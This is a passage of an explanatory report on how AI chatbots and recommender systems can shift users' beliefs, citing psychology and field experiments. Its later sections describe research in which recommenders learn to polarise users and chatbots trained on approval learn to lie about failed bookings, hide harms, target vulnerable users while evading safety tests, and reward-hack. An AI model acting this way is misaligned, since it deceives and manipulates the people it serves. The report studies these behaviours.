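The trap anagrams produced false insights on 37% of trials, compared with 7% to 9% for the other three kinds. A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the effects of related words and look-alike letters separately. With both together, the rate for trap anagrams was 24%. It was 12% with related words alone, 7% with look-alike letters alone and 9% with neither, and those last three rates were too close to tell apart. Planting a topic clearly raised the rate only when the puzzle also appeared to fit that topic.

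Participants rated their false insights as slightly weaker than their true ones, at 5.8 against 6.1 out of 10 in the first experiment, but the gap is too small to be much help in telling them apart. *Thinking style and psychosis proneness do not predict false insights* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that susceptibility is not limited to an unusual minority. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found in *The illusion of insight* that detailed warnings reduce false insights but do not prevent them.

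An "Aha" can also make a claim seem more credible without being evidence for it. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) showed people factual claims accompanied by anagrams. According to the abstract in Lewis's digest *I Knew It* (2020), the 300 participants rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the claim was false.

The same group then tested claims that are hard to prove or disprove. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), participants read statements such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl", unscrambled the last word and rated the statement from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). Statements averaged 7.2 when participants had an "Aha" moment while unscrambling the word, and 6.4 when they did not. In a second sample, the averages were 7.3 and 6.5.

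Researchers can't assign "Aha" moments at random, and participants reported theirs only after rating the statement, so they may have had more of them for statements they already found appealing. A further experiment partly addressed this problem by randomly assigning when people solved the anagram. The average rating was 6.9 when the anagram was part of the statement and 6.0 when people solved it ten seconds before seeing the statement. With the delay, "Aha" moments no longer made a detectable difference to ratings. This is good evidence that solving the anagram within the statement raised its rating, but weaker evidence that the "Aha" itself was responsible, because the effect of the delay was not statistically clear among correctly solved anagrams.

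A persuader could leave the last step of an argument to the audience, so that people feel they reached the conclusion themselves. Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, suggests that advertisements with riddles may already do this. A chatbot could do it by laying out three facts and letting the user draw the obvious conclusion. The feeling of having worked something out is also a poor reason to believe a chatbot that has just called one's theory a breakthrough.

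### Choices that feel free

Magicians have long used a technique called forcing, in which they steer a person's choice while the person feels free. Alice Pailhès and Gustav Kuhn tested one version in *Influencing choices with conversational primes* (2020). A performer asked people to think of any playing card while hinting at the three of diamonds, for example by tracing a diamond shape in the air. About 18% chose that card, compared with the 2% expected if every card were equally popular. Those who chose it typically reported a free choice and could not explain what had led them to it. Four out of five people thought of another card, but even this success rate would be useful to someone addressing millions of people.

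In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Participants caught at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

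The effect extends to politics, not just to judgements of strangers' faces, which matter little to most people. In *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some answers people had just given to a political questionnaire. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had been asked to argue for the reversed answers as if they were their own. A second experiment replicated the result.

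Choice blindness requires a false record of what the person said, unlike influence through a selection of true facts. An AI system that keeps notes on its users could create such a record by accident if it summarised someone's earlier opinion wrongly and then asked them to expand on it.

### Persuading oneself

The extra shift among people who gave arguments is an example of self-persuasion, in which people come to accept a view by arguing for it. Irving Janis and Bert King demonstrated this in 1954. They asked students to give a short talk from an outline, as if they sincerely held its view, while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the talk than the listeners' did. A follow-up in 1956 suggested that improvising mattered, because students who improvised their talk changed their opinions more than students who read out a script.

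One explanation is that speakers choose the arguments they find convincing, which a stranger cannot do for them. They also have less reason to be suspicious, because nobody else appears to be persuading them.

In context shaping, then, a weak prompt could have a strong effect if it gets people to produce the arguments themselves. A suggestion about cyberbullying is only a few words long, but a writer who accepts it may add a story about a niece's bad year at school and two reasons why it was typical. Producing arguments can also move people away from a suggestion, as it should have done for P5, who noticed the assistant's slant and set about contradicting it.

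### Which of these effects to rely on

Several of these experiments depend on priming, a term with a bad reputation in psychology because of one branch of the research. In a famous 1996 study, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing, the students walked at the usual speed. The effect appeared only when the experimenters expected it. Another well-known claim was that people answer more trivia questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. In 2018, 23 laboratories tested this on more than 4,000 people and found a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point.

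The claim in those studies was that a hint could change complex behaviour. Semantic priming is a simpler effect, in which reading "shovel" and "seedling" makes "gardener" come to mind more easily. Experimenters have reproduced it for decades, and the trap anagrams rely on nothing more. Iyengar and Kinder found a different kind of priming in television viewers, which affects the issues people weigh when they judge a president. None of this supports the idea that an AI system could control what people do by scattering the right words through a conversation.

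There is also strong evidence that people mistake the source of an idea. Many laboratories have reproduced cryptomnesia, and Gingerich and Sullivan (2013), in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, reviewed two decades of this work and judged source monitoring the most plausible explanation. Repeated studies have found that people are more likely to claim someone else's idea after improving it, though most of these studies come from one group in Plymouth. The work on false insights is newer and comes largely from one circle of researchers, and the card trick has even less evidence behind it.

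Results from experiments with anagrams and playing cards may not apply to politics or science. Prior opinions and social ties should make political beliefs harder to change than beliefs about the letters of ENDANGER, and a ten-second pause was enough to remove the effect of an "Aha" on statements about free will. But a false political claim may be harder to detect. Anyone who had kept the anagram on the screen could have found the mistake by counting the letters, whereas many political claims have no comparable check. In science, calculation, experiments and colleagues can expose a false insight, but only if the person who had it submits it to them.

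The memory experiments are easier to apply outside the laboratory, since people at work do take an idea from a chatbot, write it up and move on. However, those experiments measured whether people knew where an idea came from, not how firmly they believed it. A participant could be certain they had thought of eco-friendly materials unaided and still think the idea was a weak answer to plastic in the oceans.

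## Feeds and recommendations: what the field experiments found

Field experiments on social media test what people come to believe when researchers change their feeds for weeks or months.

### How a feed gets its order

Each time someone opens a social media app, the ranking software gathers candidates, typically hundreds or thousands of posts out of many millions. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from accounts the user does not follow, often because people with similar habits have liked them. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely this user is to like, answer or repost each candidate. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

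score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(repost) + …

The ranking system puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, then adjusts the list, for example by spacing out posts from the same author and inserting advertisements.

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. Soon afterwards it listed the weights, which were 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking a provocative political post and a 3% chance of replying. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores about 0.12 and the political post about 0.43, so the political post ranks higher even though the user is less than half as likely to like it.

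The order of posts in a feed affects which ones people open. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed and asked them to pick between one and three of ten posts to read further. They rotated the posts so that the same one appeared first for some people and eighth for others. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%, though participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choices. Position did not affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. As with search results, ranking seems to work mainly by directing attention.

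### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. The change of feed did not detectably affect their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party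 and towards the other one.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the feed's ranking but pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Among 23,377 users, these sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw and 54% of what the control group saw. After three months, the two groups did not differ measurably on any of eight attitudes, including opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims.

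These results count against the idea that a few months in an echo chamber make people noticeably more extreme, but they don't rule out smaller effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Political posts also made up only about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed. Everyone in both experiments had been using a ranked feed beforehand, and if ranking had already influenced their opinions, a few months without it might not undo that.

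### Switching the ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023, X let users choose between a "Following" tab, which showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order, and a "For you" tab, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers recruited active US users without X's involvement, randomly assigned each one to a tab, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final sample of 4,965 people included some who switched in each direction and some who kept the feed they already used.

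A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen under each setting.

| What the feed contained | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
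| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

About 1,200 people began on the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm ended up more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They scored 4.7 points higher (42.5% against 37.8%) on a measure of how far people shared Republican policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions on policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21), a shift that would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change.

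Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed, so a reversal as large as the original shift would very probably have shown up.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who were switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The algorithm had shown them posts by strangers, and some participants had followed those strangers. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

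The researchers then compared what the two groups would have seen on the chronological tab, where the posts depend only on which accounts a user follows. Conservative accounts' share of those posts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the summer on the algorithmic feed. The comparison rests on a small group, but it suggests that the algorithm had changed which accounts people followed, an effect that would last after they turned it off. That would also help explain the results at Meta, where users who were taken off the ranked feed kept their friends, pages and groups.

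The experiment does not prove that the newly followed accounts caused the change of opinion, because nobody was assigned to follow them. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did assign people to follow particular accounts. Between August and December 2024, they recommended five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube to Americans aged 18 to 45, and paid some of them $20 for each quiz they answered correctly about the creators' videos. Around the election, people with progressive creators held more liberal policy views than people with creators who avoided politics, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Part of that gap arose because the people with creators who avoided politics moved to the right, perhaps because they spent more time on platforms where conservative content was doing well. Some creators argued openly for a side, so the result mixes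 context shaping with open persuasion. Still, it shows that following different accounts for a few months can move opinion by roughly as much as switching on X's algorithm did.

There are other possible reasons for the asymmetry on X. Only 24% of participants began on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, because the algorithmic feed was the default. They were slightly older, more often college-educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences left the results unchanged, but people who choose the chronological feed may also react differently to being switched to the algorithmic one, and adjusting for age or education would not reveal that. A simpler explanation is that opinions persist. Someone who concluded last year that the Trump investigations were unfair has no particular reason to change their mind because the feed has changed.

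It is also unclear which change to the feed caused the shift. Conservative posts rose by only about 2.5 percentage points, and even the algorithmic feed contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The largest change in political content was that posts from news outlets fell by more than half. An activist's post about a court case may have more influence on a reader who no longer sees a news report on the same case. The experiment made all these changes at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, but the sample was too small to be sure.

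### Whether anyone has to intend the slant

These results don't show whether anyone at X wanted a conservative feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the slant may be a by-product of engagement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he argues that the algorithm promoted posts that drew a lot of reaction, and that in the United States in 2023 these happened to be more conservative. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Gauthier and colleagues also warn that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

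The slant differs between platforms and between users. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) built artificial users with political leanings from far left to far right, and reported their conclusion in the title *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes two studies from the 2024 US election. One found that TikTok pushed even accounts with a left-leaning history towards right-leaning videos. The other, on X, found a rightward tilt for new users, while established users got more of what they already agreed with. Like the audit of search engines, these studies cover only what a platform shows.

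### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes thousands of things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed on X and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The server counted posts with at least four of these features as hostile, then sent back a rearranged feed. This added about three seconds to the first page load.

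The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one half of the study, it then pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other half, it added hostile posts that suited the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both results barely reached statistical significance at the usual threshold, but they point in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts caused the change.

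In short surveys inside the feed, anger also changed by about five points out of 100 and sadness by about four, but these effects were gone by the final survey. When the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. So a feed can make people like their opponents slightly more or less without their noticing that anyone has changed it.

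Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried the same technique for much longer and on more platforms. They gave 9,386 people an extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit, and ran it for six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the normal ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

- The first moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
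- The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, on subjects that suited the user.

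Taken together, the five rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own side. Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the other side, so their 2.1 degrees is not directly comparable with this figure. The ranker that added news and the one that moved insults down had the largest individual effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations.

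The rankers had no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence. Even people who received extra news for months did not score higher on a test of news knowledge. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook but about 20 seconds more on X.

The effect of such a change could be larger, because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and each participant's friends and favourite creators still had the ordinary ranking. If a platform changed everybody's feed, creators might post different things. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used a simulation to study such collective effects. They fitted a model to five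 years of retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets, then gave all the simulated users a chronological feed. Users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of rival camps overlapped more. The model includes retweets but not opinions, so it can show how patterns of attention might change but not whether anyone's opinions would.

### Recommended videos

On video sites, the worry has been that each recommendation leads to something more extreme. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with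 the video they had just seen, and the others got three.

The slanted recommendations lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised it by 6 points among liberals, but opinions barely changed. The largest clear effect, among moderates in one of the three experiments, was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some people a fixed series of increasingly extreme videos and again found little change. The first video, which the researchers chose at random for moderates, did affect their views, so a single video can matter even when a modest slant in the next few recommendations has little effect. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so they provide little evidence about people who follow recommendations for years.

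A larger change in the mix of videos had a clearer effect. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, made a working copy of TikTok and had over 8,500 Americans scroll through it for four minutes. Some feeds included clips by influencers who praise China, some included clips from Chinese state media, and the rest had neither. The influencers made viewers more favourable to China by about 0.1 on a four-point scale for each minute watched, while state media made them less favourable by about 0.05 a minute.

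All participants had agreed beforehand that they might see material from the Chinese government. One explanation for the difference is that viewers recognised state media as propaganda and resisted it, but saw a tour of a modern Chinese city as entertainment. The content may also explain it, since the most effective influencer clips showed electric cars and infrastructure, whereas many of the state clips that backfired attacked the United States. The researchers measured opinions only once, right after participants finished scrolling.

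Ranking also affects the comments under a video. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) reports that accounts with different politics got largely the same comments, but in a different order on some videos. People who read only the first few comments on those videos could get different impressions of what other viewers think.

### Generated feeds and assistants that speak first

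All these experiments rearranged or added existing posts, but a feed can also consist of generated ones. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. A platform could in principle generate the post with the highest predicted score instead of searching for it, and make a different version for each viewer. Ranking would then routinely involve fabricating posts as well as selecting and ordering them. The experiments on ordinary feeds cannot show how much this would add to the feeds' effects.

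Proactive assistants also select which of the day's events to bring up, and when. OpenAI's Dots, which compete with Meta's Muse, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, as Fortune reported in December 2026. In the Reddit experiment, people could still see and choose a post in eighth place, but if an assistant mentions two items out of forty, its user may never learn about the other thirty-eight. The assistant could also use the user's calendar and messages to estimate when a suggestion would be most welcome, which could be convenient and would give the suggestion more influence.

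Outsiders will find such systems difficult to study. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that platforms constantly run large experiments on their users and seldom disclose them, while independent researchers are limited to browser extensions, mock-ups and occasional partnerships. They recommend working on open networks such as Bluesky, where anyone can build a ranking system and let users try it. Researchers have no such access to personal assistants, which work inside private accounts.

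### Which opinions moved

The clearest changes on X were in which problems people thought important, as agenda setting would predict, and in how they judged events in the news. Timing may help explain the change in those judgments. Prosecutors brought several sets of charges against Trump during the summer of the experiment, so people were forming opinions on those cases while the algorithm was selecting what they read about them. Party loyalty, by contrast, is usually years old, and a few weeks of posts add little to what a person already knows about the two parties.

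Familiarity with the issue is not the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues chose the minimum wage partly because opinions on it are less fixed than opinions on gun control, but slanted recommendations hardly changed views on the minimum wage either. Seven weeks of an altered feed may simply have more effect than 23 minutes.

Attitudes to parties can change when the content is openly political and people keep watching it. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, creators who mostly discussed politics made their followers warmer towards the Democrats and cooler towards Trump, and raised the share who reported voting for Kamala Harris by several percentage points. Effects on what people do are less consistent. These followers were no more likely to vote, and the China videos did not affect how many viewers signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen. But when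 Chmel and colleagues let participants direct donations to causes weeks after the election, following progressive creators shifted the balance towards liberal causes by about 10 percentage points.

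## Systems that learn to change what their users want

The slant of X's feed may have been a by-product of ranking posts by engagement. A system trained on engagement could also learn to show people whatever will make them easier to please later, even if its builders never intended it.

### A ten-round example

In the usual model, a user has a state, meaning the tastes, beliefs and moods that determine how likely they are to click on each kind of content. The content they see can change that state. The system can't observe the state directly, but it earns a reward for every click.

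Suppose a video app shows a user one of two kinds of content in each of ten rounds. The user clicks on content B, perhaps cookery videos, with probability 0.5 throughout. Content A is about celebrity feuds, and the user clicks on it with probability 0.3 for two rounds. By then the user's taste has shifted, and the probability rises to 0.9. The expected numbers of clicks are:

B in every round: 10 × 0.5 = 5

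A in every round: (2 × 0.3) + (8 × 0.9) = 7.8

A system that looks one step ahead picks B, which gets 0.5 clicks to A's 0.3, while a system that maximises the total over all ten rounds picks A. A gets 0.4 fewer clicks than B over the first two rounds combined and 0.4 more in each later round, so their totals are equal after three rounds and A is ahead from the fourth.

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward, so it can learn to change users' tastes without being told that tastes can change. It only has to try A on enough users for long enough to pick up the pattern of early losses and later gains. The total reward doesn't show whether users are glad of the change, since the same numbers could come from someone who has to hear jazz twice to enjoy it.

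A system that looks only one step ahead can still cause such changes. If the user's initial probability of clicking on A had been 0.6, the short-sighted system would also have chosen A and shifted the user's taste.

### Changing the users instead of the predictions

An algorithm's output can change the data it later receives. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. For example, a news service judged by how well it predicts clicks can score higher by improving its predictions or by ending up with more predictable readers. Its readers can become more predictable if its articles change their interests or drive some of them away. Such shifts are not always harmful. A good collision alarm also changes its own data, because drivers who hear it avoid the crash it predicted.

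Developers might hope to prevent harmful shifts by training a system to consider only immediate rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training agents nearly always did.

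The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had cooperated earlier collected points from those choices, so they scored well and were copied more often. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each agent was still trained to ignore the future. In principle, a company could get the same result by testing several versions of a short-sighted recommender for weeks and keeping the one with the most engagement.

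Population-based training had a similar effect in a simulated news service. It made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Both changes were possible because the researchers assumed that seeing an article raises interest in its topic and that readers who dislike the top article visit less. The simulation therefore shows that a training method can speed up such changes, but not that real readers respond this way.

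The proposed remedy, context swapping, keeps moving each copy to a different environment so that it can't benefit from changes it has caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Learning to polarise simulated readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement. They describe a causal path in which recommendations influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks, which in turn affect the system's reward. This path makes tampering possible, but a system may never learn to use it.

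To tell whether a system uses its ability to change users' opinions, researchers can compare its recommendations with those the same training would have produced if content could not change opinions. The recommendations would be the same if the system promotes alarming posts only because people already click on them, but would differ if it has learned to benefit from changing its users. This comparison does not require deciding whether software can have intentions.

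For their simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to offer 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side strengthens left-wing and right-wing users' preference for their own side. One moderate left-wing user began with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25% on a centrist one and 10% on a right-wing one.

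The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing left-wing users' reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which strengthened their preference for the left. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and did not try to polarise the centrist because that would not have produced extra clicks.

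The strategy depends on the assumption that opposing views polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on studies of social media, but Nyhan and colleagues saw no such effect when they cut like-minded posts on Facebook. The gain was also small, since a crude recommender that chose at random for ten rounds, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. Even so, the trained recommender settled on polarising its users each time the researchers retrained it.

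One possible remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's tastes, instead of for actual clicks. The system would then get no reward for changing the user. But if the user became interested in politics independently, and the model wasn't updated on their new behaviour, the system would keep recommending the old material.

### Estimating the shift before release

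Before releasing a new recommender, a platform could also try to predict how it would change users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The model inferred the users' preferences and predicted how these would develop under a different recommender.

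Deciding which changes are unwanted is harder. Carroll and colleagues compared users' preferences with two rough standards: their initial preferences and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then trained recommenders to choose items that would score well by both standards and by the user's current preferences. The table gives the average total score in simulated engagement.

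| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but mostly from items users would not have valued under their original preferences. The penalty largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by 30%, to slightly below the level of the short-sighted system. A company that had adopted long-term training to increase engagement would have little commercial reason to add the penalty.

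The method still ranked the recommenders correctly when the researchers used only the learned model of users for training and evaluation. However, they had designed the simulation so that some preferences made users more predictable, which rewarded the long-term system for steering users towards them. Random recommendations are also a questionable standard, since a good music service should change people's tastes more than a random playlist does.

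### Which preferences to serve

An instruction to serve the user's preferences doesn't clearly rule out manipulation. In the ten-round example, the user prefers B at the beginning and A at the end, so it's unclear which choice follows the instruction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this ambiguity by letting the function that scores the system's actions change along with the user.

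In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total returns to zero after the second exposure and is positive from the third onwards. By the standard of Bob's original preferences, the system has harmed him, but the new Bob would approve.

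Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. This rule also doesn't always prevent the system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, but living as a poet makes him hate it.

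They also prove a general result about long-term planning. Suppose that a user has two possible sets of preferences, that one action irreversibly switches the user from the first to the second, and that the system's environment has no randomness. If the system can earn a higher average reward per round after the switch than it could without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal strategy includes the switch. This is because the system loses reward only once by changing the user, but gains in every later round. In the ten-round example, the average is 0.9 after the switch and 0.5 without it.

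A longer horizon is sometimes safer. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces users' trust over time, so a system that optimizes for the short term will use it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what a system should maximise, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
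|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the user ends up approving |
| The user's at the start | The system may obstruct a genuine change of mind |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | The system cannot help the user improve on that development, and may still influence them badly |
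| The user's at each moment, with no influence on its development allowed | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The user's immediate reaction to each action | Clickbait still pays, and the system cannot plan |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the user could come to have, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

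The last rule allows a system to influence people if both their old and new selves would consider the change good. A language tutor might pass, but conspiracy videos would not. In many disputed cases the old and new selves disagree, so someone still has to decide which changes are legitimate.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot developers can train on thumbs-up ratings much as platforms train on clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had succeeded.

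In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Trained on ratings alone, the chatbot learned to shape context by selection, leaving out the harms and making users more likely to go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic.

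The researchers also tested conversations modelled on therapy in which only 2% of users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their harmful wishes. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged those wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users.

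Mixing in safety training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler behaviour. For example, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, such as by mentioning the weather in New York. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour much worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

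El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, got similar results by training language models to win over simulated audiences. Although the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful, a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more.

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but this was a rise from only about 0.10% to 0.13% of replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell.

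The trained chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye too often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called reward hacking. The extra goodbyes were easy to spot, but the model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, which would be harder to notice in use. Han and colleagues measured reactions to the chatbot, but not whether it changed what users believed or wanted.

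Ratings from ordinary use suggest that users sometimes approve of influence more harmful than cheerful goodbyes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on these ratings alone could therefore encourage such conversations, although the comparison doesn't show why users liked them.

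### Evidence from real users

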